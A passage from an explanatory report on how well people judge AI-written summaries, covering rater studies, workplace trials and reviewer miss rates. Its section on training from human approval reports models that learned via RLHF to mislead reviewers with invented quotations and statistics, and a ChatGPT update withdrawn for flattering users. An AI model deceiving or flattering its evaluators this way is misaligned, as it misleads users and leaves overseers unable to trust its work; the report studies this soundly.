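The faithfulness scores depend on how carefully the crd workers read the sources, some of which were very long. According to the instructions for the Chinese novels, a text could exceed 100,000 characters. Reading that much in two hours would require a speed of more than 800 characters a minute, well above an ordinary reading speed, and the worker would still have six summaries to check. Few crowd workers are likely to have read whole novels carefully.

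The raters who judged the summaries of novels agreed well about faithfulness, with an alpha of 0.74, but they could have done so without checking the source. They could compare the six summaries of a novel with each other and mark down whichever one told the story differently. This would catch a model that had confused two characters, unless the other models had made the same mistake. It would also penalise a human author who alone got a difficult passage right.

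The main result doesn't depend on the novels, though. On the items that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used for the test with new summaries, the original human summaries scored higher on faithfulness by 0.34 points for the novels and 0.32 for the groups of news articles, which are much easier to check. The figure for the novels is weak evidence on its own, but the similar figure for news makes a general human advantage more believable.

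The choice of raters is another limit, because applicants for each collection were tested against only one expert's ratings. For the European laws, one person's ratings of 20 items set the standard for 24 languages, and the experts could use translation tools for languages they did not read well. If that expert preferred the tone of official summaries, the test would have selected raters who did too.

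Even the people who know a source best can misjudge a summary of it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had each of the five models write an abstract of the group's unpublished paper, and marked eight errors in the results, at least one in each abstract. Most are clear. For example, Claude's abstract names the wrong measure of agreement, and GPT's names the wrong model as closest to the human summaries. One is debatable. The models had served as judges elsewhere in the study, and according to Gemini's abstract, letting them judge their own work mainly raised their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers marked this as the reverse of their finding that the effect showed mainly in coherence and conciseness.

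Neither version fully matches the paper's figures. Including the models' judgements of themselves reduced the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on informativeness. Gemini's abstract was therefore right about faithfulness and wrong about informativeness. The paper's wording was based on the few cases where the lead changed sides, all of which concerned coherence or conciseness. A reviewer who checked Gemini's statement against only that wording would have marked all of it wrong.

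### When the human adds something true

Whether a human summary counts as more accurate also depends on what reviewers check it against. Suppose the human writer adds that the drug has been sold since 2019 for another condition, which is true but not in the trial report. A model adds the same sentence but wrongly gives the year as 2016. If reviewers check only against the report, both summaries lose marks for unsupported additions. If they can consult other references, only the model's summary loses marks.

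Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that checking summaries against the source alone has made human writers look less accurate than they are. They think people more often add outside information deliberately, to help the reader, while models more often make it up. They tested this with four automatic fact-checking methods, which split a summary into small claims and look for evidence to support each one. With both the source and the web as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

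When the methods could not search the web, the human summaries stayed ahead by about 0.06 on four of the five collections. On SciNews, the models averaged 0.74 and the human texts scored only 0.69. Those human texts are news articles that explain research to the public, so their writers added background that the original papers lacked. The human score recovered when the methods could search the web again.

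This supports the argument for SciNews, but the other four collections show that human writers don't generally score lower than models when summaries are checked against the source. They did so only where the task invited explanation. The web search may also have favoured the human texts. Because these are public, a search for evidence could return the human summary itself, or an article that repeats it, and that page would be counted as support. This would help a human author's additions more than a model's. Unless the methods excluded such pages, part of the recovery on SciNews could be circular.

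The crowd workers' faithfulness scores are similarly complicated, because the workers were told to check each claim against the source first but to use outside references for widely accepted general knowledge. A true addition could therefore still get full marks, and some of the human lead on faithfulness may be credit for useful context. An organisation that wants to know whether a model sticks to its source should mark every addition as absent from the source and separately record whether it is true. H's sentence about 2019 would then count against its faithfulness without being treated as an invention.

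### Comparisons at work

Workplace studies use documents an organisation deals with and reviewers who know them. Their results vary even more than those of the research collections.

Australia's financial services regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), ran a trial with Amazon Web Services in January and February 2024. As Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes, a model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, using prompts for specific content such as mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), five ASIC employees assessed human and machine summaries without knowing that a machine had written any of them, although three said afterwards they had suspected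 it. The human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the machine summaries scored 35 (47%).

The scores for each criterion are more informative than the total. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) reports that the machine scored 10 out of 15 for coherence, close to the staff's 12. For listing the mentions of ASIC with some context, the machine scored 5 and the staff 15. For recommendations about conflicts of interest, the machine scored 5 and the staff only 8. A reviewer who used the staff's summaries as the standard for that last criterion would have been comparing the machine's summaries with text that the assessors thought mediocre.

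ASIC's result is weak evidence about current models. The trial used Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta that many later models have surpassed, and the testers had only a week to improve their prompts. Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators' Jobs Easier, For Now* quotes the trial report, which stressed that the trial had tested one model on one task and that future models would very probably do better.

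In British primary care, the human advantage was much smaller, even with a model from the same period. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors invented 70 patient records, each with ten visits over at least two years. For every record, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written it each produced a summary of about 100 words, following the same instructions. Three other doctors rated both summaries. The human summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00. GPT-4's summary had the higher average for 25 of the 70 records.

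The human summaries did well because they were selective. Reviewers agreed that a human summary contained nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings, compared with 40% for GPT-4. But GPT-4's summaries were less likely to omit important information, and reviewers more often said they would accept them for clinical use without edits. Accuracy was similar, with 11 inaccuracies noted in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. In one case, GPT-4 gave the wrong reason why a doctor had increased a diabetes drug, writing that the patient's condition was getting worse when in fact the patient was tolerating the drug well.

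Reviewers correctly guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written the summary 90% of the time, so these ratings were not truly blind. The same seven doctors wrote the records and the human summaries, rated the summaries, and co-authored the study. A small preference for their colleagues' style could account for much of the human summaries' 0.39-point lead.

People wrote far better notes than AI programs in a study for the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to American veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, and the medical news service HealthDay (2026) reported them. Eighteen people and eleven AI scribes (programs that turn a recorded conversation with a patient into a doctor's note) wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty reviewers scored the notes from 1 to 5 on ten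 qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases.

The widest gap was for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. That case seems to have been unusually bad. Averaged across all five cases, the AI notes' largest shortfall on any of the ten qualities was 1.23 points, for thoroughness. A shortfall that large on every quality would total about 12 points, roughly half the gap for back pain. With only five cases, a single awkward recording can have a large influence on the average.

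Researchers at Stony Brook University found the opposite with discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. According to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, hospital doctors and primary care doctors compared human summaries of 60 hospital stays, each 7 to 21 days long, with summaries from a system that clinicians had helped to design. They preferred the system's summary for 57 of the 60 stays (95%), rated its summaries higher for accuracy and completeness, and found fewer omissions in them. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much harm those errors were likely to do.

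### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Source | Human author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | novels, papers, news, talks, laws | editors, journalists, researchers and officials | human ahead overall, two models ahead on coherence |
| ASIC trial | five submissions to an inquiry | the regulator's staff | human ahead, 81% to 47% |
| Shemtob and colleagues | simulated patient records | doctors, after a median of 7 minutes' reading | human slightly ahead, AI better on omissions |
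| Veterans Health Administration | recordings of five visits | 18 note takers | human ahead in all five cases |
| Stony Brook | records of long hospital stays | hospital staff | AI preferred for 95% of stays |

The age of the models explains some of ASIC's result but not the whole pattern. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the doctors in a study that began in 2023, while AI scribes did much worse than humans in a study published in 2026.

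The task is part of the explanation. ASIC wanted its model to find every mention of the regulator, and a single omission is obvious in a task like that. A general summary leaves its author more freedom, and reviewers may not notice what is missing. The Stony Brook system was designed around the specific information doctors need after a patient goes home, whereas ASIC had only a week to adapt a general model to its needs.

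The input matters too. An AI scribe has to recognise speech and decide which parts of a conversation belong in a note. A misheard word can end up in an otherwise well-written note. The simulated primary care records were already in writing, so GPT-4 only had to condense them.

The evidence is mixed on whether machines have an advantage with longer sources, where people may tire. On the research papers in SciNews, AI judges rated the human texts higher on informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third. But the machine won on the Stony Brook records, which were also long.

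That difference could come from how much time the human authors had. The SciNews texts were written for publication, whereas hospital doctors usually write discharge summaries between other duties. The doctors in the primary care study spent a median of about seven minutes reading each record, which is most of a standard ten-minute appointment in Britain. Under everyday pressure they would probably read less and omit more. None of these studies varied the author's time while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is a guess. An organisation could test it by having some staff write summaries in ten minutes and others in an hour, then mixing both kinds, unlabelled, with the other summaries under review.

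Which summary wins can depend on the question reviewers answer. In the primary care study, the doctors' summaries had the higher overall score, but GPT-4's would have won if reviewers had been asked only whether a summary was fit for use without edits. The Stony Brook figure of 95% counts only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the machine's summaries were slightly better or much better.

The choice of human summary therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the organisation is deciding whether to replace its current summaries, it should use ones that staff wrote in their normal working time, including the hurried ones. If it wants a standard for judging what a model has lost or changed, it should give the writer enough time and have a second person check the summary against the source. The 12 inaccuracies in the primary care doctors' 70 summaries suggest that this check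 would often find errors.

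## Why does fluent wording make lost meaning hard to see?

In the drug-trial example, all three invented reviewers ranked the smooth but inaccurate Summary A above the clumsy but accurate Summary B. They could not have spotted the inaccuracy from A's wording alone, because its grammar is correct and its two halves fit together. Real reviewers can make the same mistake for several reasons, some of which apply even when they try hard.

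### Fluency is quicker to judge than faithfulness

A reader can tell in seconds that summary A reads well, but checking whether it is right means looking up each statement in the trial report. Someone with thirty summaries to review and a deadline will be tempted to judge accuracy by how well the summary reads. Hosking and colleagues expected their crowd workers to take this kind of shortcut, since people who rate texts look for ways to make the task easier. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.94 on whether a text refused to do its task, which is obvious, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes work to check.

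Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency", and they have found that people treat it as a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported in 2010 that listeners found trivia less believable when it was spoken in a foreign accent, but later replications have had mixed results. Participants in these experiments judged isolated statements without looking them up, so the effect is probably weaker for a reviewer who has the source open.

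Evaluators of machine translation faced the same problem. In the early 1990s, evaluations for DARPA, the American defence research agency, began to score adequacy (how much of the original meaning a translation keeps) separately from fluency. But in 2007, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found that the two scores were closely correlated in a large translation contest, and suspected that judges had trouble telling adequacy and fluency apart. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a poor system damages both grammar and meaning. More worryingly, in a small 2018 study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat, readers' trust fell much more after a clumsy translation than after a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

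Reviewers of machine-written texts can also fail to judge each quality separately, as when the crowd workers reported extra factual errors in texts written for a different prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that reviewers form a first impression and then find errors that fit it. They think precise instructions, several worked examples and trained reviewers would reduce this effect but not remove it. A good first impression may likewise lead reviewers to miss errors, and their second experiment, on tone, comes closer to testing that.

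### Confident wording

For this experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the requests they gave five models. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the subject very well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. A third asked for technical language, and a fourth asked for words suited to a child. The models produced 1,500 texts for the same three tasks as in the first experiment. One group of crowd workers gave the texts overall scores, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

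A change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth. Compared with those verdicts, the crowd workers under-reported both factual errors and "inconsistencies", places where a text misrepresents what the model was given. They missed more of these errors when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious.

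The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowd workers, influenced by the tone, reported more errors in the cautious texts.

Complex language had no such effect on factual errors. Workers reported them at about the same rate in simple and complex texts, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. But workers wrongly saw both assertive and complex texts as less repetitive.

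Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't establish that a confident tone raises scores, since a good text may also sound more confident. The error counts are better evidence of tone's effect because the researchers controlled it.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to summaries. The people who designed the experiment also supplied the correct answers, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The results combine three kinds of text, only one of which was summaries. The cautious instruction also made models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, so the researchers left refusals out of the main analysis, though including them did not significantly change the conclusions. The models date from 2023, but their age matters less because the finding is about readers.

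There is similar evidence from programming. In a study by Samia Kabir and colleagues, which Hosking and colleagues cite, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Participants still preferred the human answers more often than not, so style did not outweigh everything else.

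Belem and colleagues found that models tend to raise the certainty of what they rewrite, which makes confident wording a particular problem in summaries. If Hosking and colleagues are right, the added confidence also makes a reviewer less likely to notice the change. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing the strength of the verbs in the summary and the source in a separate step.

### Omissions leave no mark

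An omission is harder to notice than a doubtful statement because it gives the reviewer nothing to look up. A reader would see the gap if someone deleted the third item from a numbered list of five findings, but not if the same finding were missing from a smooth paragraph. Summary C reads like a complete account of the drug trial, even though it leaves out that two hospitals stopped early.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* gives the example of a customer who reviews a headlamp, complains about its stiff headband and fiddly charging port, and takes off two stars. The machine's summary describes the lamp as bright, versatile and perfect for camping. The customer may have said all of that, but a shopper who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect that there were complaints.

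Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports on a University of California San Diego study, published in December 2025, in which models changed the sentiment of customers' reviews in 26.5% of cases. (An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), put the share at 21.86%.) The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or models' summaries of them. People who read positive summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews.

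That is a large difference, but the comparison was with full reviews, not human summaries. A person asked to shorten the headlamp review might also have dropped the charging port. The researchers had picked strongly positive or negative reviews, and the participants had little at stake. One suggested cause is that models rely too much on the start of a text, which would distort summaries of reviews that leave their complaints until the end. In the earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues found this bias in only 5.94% of cases, so it probably accounts for a minority of the changes.

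Developers and users can make some omissions visible through the prompt. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined answers to users' questions, not summaries. When the models had stored notes describing the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user asked for a simple answer, the models left out information that mattered to the user's decision. A one-line instruction told them to keep such information and to disclose any omissions, but the resulting answers mostly disclosed gaps without filling them. The missing information returned when each model, without seeing the notes, first listed the points the user had to know.

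A statement that details are missing still helps a reviewer, because it makes the omission visible. A reviewer can also use the method that worked better, which is to list what the summary must contain before reading it.

### Checking from memory

Reviewers who know a document well may check a summary against their memory of it, but reading the summary can change that memory. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They based their experiment on one from 1978, in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed that a misleading question could make people remember a yield sign where they had seen a stop sign.

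Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* describes an experiment in which people watched an animated video of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, they read a ChatGPT summary that named either the right sign or the other one. The researchers then asked which sign had been in the video, telling people to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary. Of the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% answered correctly after an accurate summary, but only 44.8% after a misleading one.

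Readers saw the summary one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before moving on, according to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, so they had not merely skimmed it. A warning made no statistically significant difference. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that, among people who got the misleading version, 46.3% answered correctly if they thought a machine had written it and 43.4% if they thought a person had.

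The gap of almost 39 points overstates the damage a bad summary does on its own, because the accurate summary reminded the other group of the right answer. People who read no summary would probably have scored in between. The misleading sign was also part of the experiment's design, so the result shows how an error affects readers, not how often models make one.

The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) describes a study in which researchers separately had ChatGPT and Gemini write twenty summaries of two short videos. The summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details on average, and nineteen of the twenty left out the collision. These figures are weak evidence about summaries of written documents, because a model has to work out what is happening in a video before it can summarise it.

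Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave 180 people an article and then assigned them to five conditions, including a misleading summary. Readers of that summary had slightly more false memories than the comparison groups, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. A conversation with a misleading chatbot had a larger effect. With roughly 36 people per condition, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary.

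In a larger experiment on police reports, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, a report written by AI. According to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in the report could distort people's memory of the incident. Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

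Reading the source first is therefore not enough. A doctor who read the drug-trial report yesterday and reads Summary A today may wrongly remember that the committee backed wider use, and approve the summary because of that memory. Looking up every statement again is safer, even in a familiar document. Notes made straight after reading the source also help, because a later summary can't change them.

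### Training on human approval

Readers' habits may also affect how models learn to write. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to raise its predicted ratings. If people overlook errors in convincing text, this training can reward a model for being convincing instead of correct.

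In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the other task, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Reviewers weren't told which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

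The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with ratings of similar arguments and once with public preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which roughly matched how people checked them. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

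| Training signal | Rise in approval | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Public preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

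To keep the comparison fair, the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, reviewers made more mistakes after the model was trained than they would have by guessing at random.

Training made the model's errors harder to spot. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which reviewers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the reviewer cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Some faulty programs passed every test that reviewers wrote for them. Lack of effort doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's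 programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct outputs. Those models improved at the tasks and misled reviewers far less often when their outputs were wrong. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, not from this kind of training itself.

Reviewers had only three minutes per passage, which limits how far the result applies. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 English words, so reading a whole one in that time would require more than 1,200 words a minute. Reviewers could search for a relevant paragraph but could not read the full passage. The experiment therefore shows what happens in a hurried check, and a reviewer who took more time might do much better.

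Neither task was summarisation, either. Arguing for an answer is an open attempt to persuade, which a summary usually isn't. The same training could plausibly teach models to write unfaithful summaries that look sound, but this experiment didn't test that, and its models were tiny by current standards. Hosking and colleagues offer a little more evidence from a mix of tasks that included summarisation. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback in this way, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary because the models came from different companies and differed in other ways.

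Larger models have had related problems since. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery and hidden errors are different faults, but both can arise when a model learns from what pleases people. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid some of this by having software check the answers. A summary's faithfulness is harder to reward this way because a person or another model still has to judge whether the source supports each statement.

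## How many errors do attentive reviewers miss?

Haste may explain many of the mistakes that Wen and colleagues' reviewers made, but the reviewers in *STORYSUMM* had a fairer chance. Subbiah and colleagues used 32 short stories posted by amateur writers on Reddit, a discussion site. The stories average 767 words, which most people can read in a few minutes, and they are obscure enough that the models had probably never seen summaries of them. Three models summarised each story in about a paragraph, for 96 summaries in total. Reviewers may still have the same difficulties today, although even the newest of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now out of date.

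In a pilot, Subbiah and colleagues asked workers from two websites whether the summaries were faithful. Four workers from each site judged every summary, which passed if at least three approved it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97% of the summaries. Workers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%. The last two figures match those for the 33 summaries by older models, so the pilot probably covered only those. An organisation relying on Mechanical Turk would have concluded that the models rarely made mistakes.

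### Three groups of reviewers

For the main study, three groups checked all 96 summaries in different ways:

1. Three Upwork freelancers, who had passed a short test, judged each sentence and explained every objection. A summary failed if at least two of them flagged the same sentence.
2. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they all gave the same verdict. This took about ten hours in total.
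3. Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had proposed, wrote down whether they agreed with each one, and then judged the whole summary.

The first group agreed almost perfectly on individual sentences, with a kappa of 0.85. Before their discussions, the experts all agreed on only 46% of the summaries, but they found more errors than the first group.

The freelancers marked 35 summaries as unfaithful and passed the other 61 (63.5%). The experts marked 43, including 19 that the freelancers had passed, but missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. The group with GPT-4's suggestions marked 65. Subbiah and colleagues then merged the results. They accepted every error that the freelancers and experts reported, and reviewed the third group's errors to remove false reports. The merged list had 60 unfaithful summaries, which left 36 (37.5%) rated faithful.

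| Reviewers | Flawed summaries caught, of 60 | Flawed summaries missed | Sound summaries failed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Experts, after discussion | 43 | 17 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 10 | 15 |

Only 20 of the 60 flawed summaries were caught by all three groups. Twelve were caught by only one group: two by the freelancers, four by the experts and six by the group with suggestions. Subbiah and colleagues therefore recommend combining different methods and reviewers.

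The two zeros in the table result from how the researchers built the merged list. They accepted everything the freelancers and the experts had flagged, so neither group could be counted as wrongly flagging a sound summary. If one expert talked the other two into a mistaken objection, it would count as an error that everyone else had missed. But all three groups may have overlooked the same error, so the true number of flawed summaries could be higher than 60.

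The freelancers' result also depends on the two-vote rule, which counted an error as missed if only one of them noticed it. Agreement was so high that there were probably few such cases, but an organisation can avoid missing these errors by following up every objection, even if only one reviewer raises it.

The third group caught the most flawed summaries partly because it failed so many. Reviewers who failed 65 of the 96 at random would catch about 41 of the 60 flawed ones, so catching 50 is less impressive than it seems. The false alarms arose because the researchers' prompt required GPT-4 to name an inconsistency, even when a summary was sound. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father through the narrator. GPT-4 objected to a summary that called the narrator a victim of the curse, and the freelancers accepted the objection, although the narrator also suffers from the curse. A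 different prompt might have caused fewer false alarms.

The freelancers caught 58% of the flawed summaries, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way because there were only 60 cases. The real uncertainty is larger, because each story has three summaries and the models can make the same error in all of them. In one story, the narrator visits the grave of a mother who had been cruel, and all three summaries gave the visit a warm tone. A reviewer who misunderstood that scene could miss the error in all three.

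The errors of newer models seem to have been harder to catch. The freelancers failed 15 summaries by the three older models, and all three freelancers had flagged the same sentence in nine of these. They had all flagged the same sentence in only five of the 20 summaries they failed by newer models. If that trend has continued, reviewers of today's models will come across fewer errors but miss a larger share of them.

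### Two errors that reviewers missed

In the first story, a man asks a woman to be his valentine and spends the next day dreaming of her, and especially of her heart. He cooks pasta. When she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate. He kills her, cuts out her heart and eats it, as he has done with a different woman every year.

Claude 2's summary opens with the claim that the protagonist "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The freelancers accepted this, and the start of the story seems to support it. Only the ending shows that the narrator meant "her heart was mine" literally, and a reviewer who has already found support for the claim may not reconsider it after reading that far. Subbiah and colleagues call the error obvious once someone points it out, but a reviewer could defend the sentence. The narrator himself calls his next victim "a new love", and the killing appears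 later in the summary, so its readers would not be misled about the plot.

The second error is unambiguous. A character tries out her power on a man, who tells her he is devoted to his husband. The husband then says, "Get lost, Karen". According to the summary, she "is turned down by a gay man who calls her a Karen". This merges the two men into one, but the refusal, the gay man and the insult are all in the story, so a reviewer who looks for them one at a time will find all three. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught the error. It matters little in this story, but a summary of a court case could confuse two witnesses in the same way.

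### Are the missed errors trifles?

An organisation could tolerate missed errors if they were all unimportant, but some are not. Subbiah and colleagues found that the errors every group caught tended to concern the main events of a story, while those that some groups missed were often about small details or slight twists of meaning. One summary, for example, says that a rescue team was about to leave, which the story doesn't mention. But the experts missed a more important error in another summary, which says that Jane forces Margot to throw some tracking devices out of a window. In the story, Margot gathers the devices and Jane throws them.

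Some of the disputed sentences are also open to interpretation. For Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, two researchers went back to the same summaries and labelled each sentence as objective or subjective. Most of the sentences that reviewers had marked as unfaithful turned out to be subjective as well. The researchers found four reasons:

- the summary uses a word that overlaps in meaning with the story's wording but suggests something else;
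- it assumes a very minor detail;
- it skips an important cause;
- it makes explicit what the story only implies.

Loose wording was the most common reason. But the researchers derived these categories from reviewers' disagreements, so they could have classified an error that some reviewers overlooked as a matter of interpretation.

A further test suggests that interpretation only partly explains why reviewers disagree. Subbiah and colleagues had a model write deliberately ambiguous versions of some sentences and clear versions of others. Three reviewers all agreed on 27% of the ambiguous sentences and on only 56% of the clear ones, and the researchers attributed many of the remaining disagreements to reviewers' mistakes. When a model rewrote doubtful sentences to match the story more closely, reviewers preferred the new version 77% of the time, so the original wording often had a weakness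 even where it was not plainly false.

Reviewers disagreed almost as often about summaries written by people. When graduate students summarised 15 of the stories, all three reviewers agreed on 76% of the students' sentences, compared with 73% of the models'. Comparing a machine summary with a human one therefore won't remove such disputes, but reviewers can record them separately. Ding and colleagues had their annotators note whether each sentence was ambiguous as well as whether the document supported it. For sentences with a clear-cut label, they arranged another check whenever the label from any of several language models differed from the annotators'.

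Outside fiction, a small change in meaning can have serious consequences. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives examples from summary sentences that human reviewers had approved. One says a city will provide a 10.4-acre site for housing, when the source reports only a recommendation to approve the outline terms. Another says the United States may take military action whatever the outcome of some meetings, when the source says there would first be one more attempt to restore weapons inspections. A third says sales-tax collection increased by 40%, when it was actually at 40%, up from 32% at the same point a year earlier.

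Reviewers also miss errors in summaries of ordinary news. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 news summaries that earlier annotators had passed. A model suggested as many possible errors as it could find, and the researchers decided which were real. They confirmed errors in 128 summaries (26%), could not decide about 88, and passed the other 284 (57%). The model's suggestions may have swayed the researchers, as GPT-4's swayed the freelancers, but two people who independently checked a sample of 150 texts agreed 88% of the time.

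Some of the errors in that collection are small. One summary of a darts final gave the loser's nationality, which the article didn't mention, and the earlier annotators missed this. Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted it as an error because they checked only against the source. An organisation that cares mainly about serious errors would need to grade the severity of the errors its reviewers find, since a count gives an unsupported nationality the same weight as a reversed condition.

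### Approving a summary that is mostly right

Zhang and colleagues suspected that reviewers who give one verdict for a whole summary often pass a flawed one because most of it is right, instead of applying the strict rule. They call this tendency averaging bias.

Suppose a summary has three sentences and the source supports only the first two. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0, so it fails. The mean is 0.67, and a reviewer who goes by general impression might well approve it.

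To find out which rule people follow, Zhang and colleagues examined four collections of texts already labelled faithful or unfaithful. AggreFact-CNN contains news summaries, AggreFact-Other contains mainly answers to questions, and DiverSumm contains summaries of documents such as scientific papers and government reports. The fourth is the set of summaries that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compiled for *HaluEval* to test whether models can recognise errors.

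Five small open models judged every sentence. For each model, the researchers calculated the minimum and the mean of its verdicts on each text and compared both with the existing labels. If a model judged every sentence correctly and the reviewers followed the strict rule, only the minimum would match the labels exactly. If the mean fits at least as well as the minimum, that suggests the reviewers were more lenient than the rule.

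The researchers also picked out texts labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. One annotator checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 such texts from each collection.

| Collection | Texts | Models for which the mean fitted better | "Faithful" texts flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
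| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The differences between using the minimum and using the mean were often small. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation with the labels was 0.39 for the minimum and 0.41 for the mean on AggreFact-CNN, and 0.39 and 0.47 on HaluEval.

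The flagged shares are only a rough guide to how many approvals were wrong. They include some mistaken flags, which raises them, and omit any error that even one of the five models missed, which lowers them. The confirmed errors also vary in importance. One summary says that Barcelona are six points clear, when the source says that their manager is six games away from winning the title. Other errors are leftover web page text, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

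### How far the averaging explanation holds

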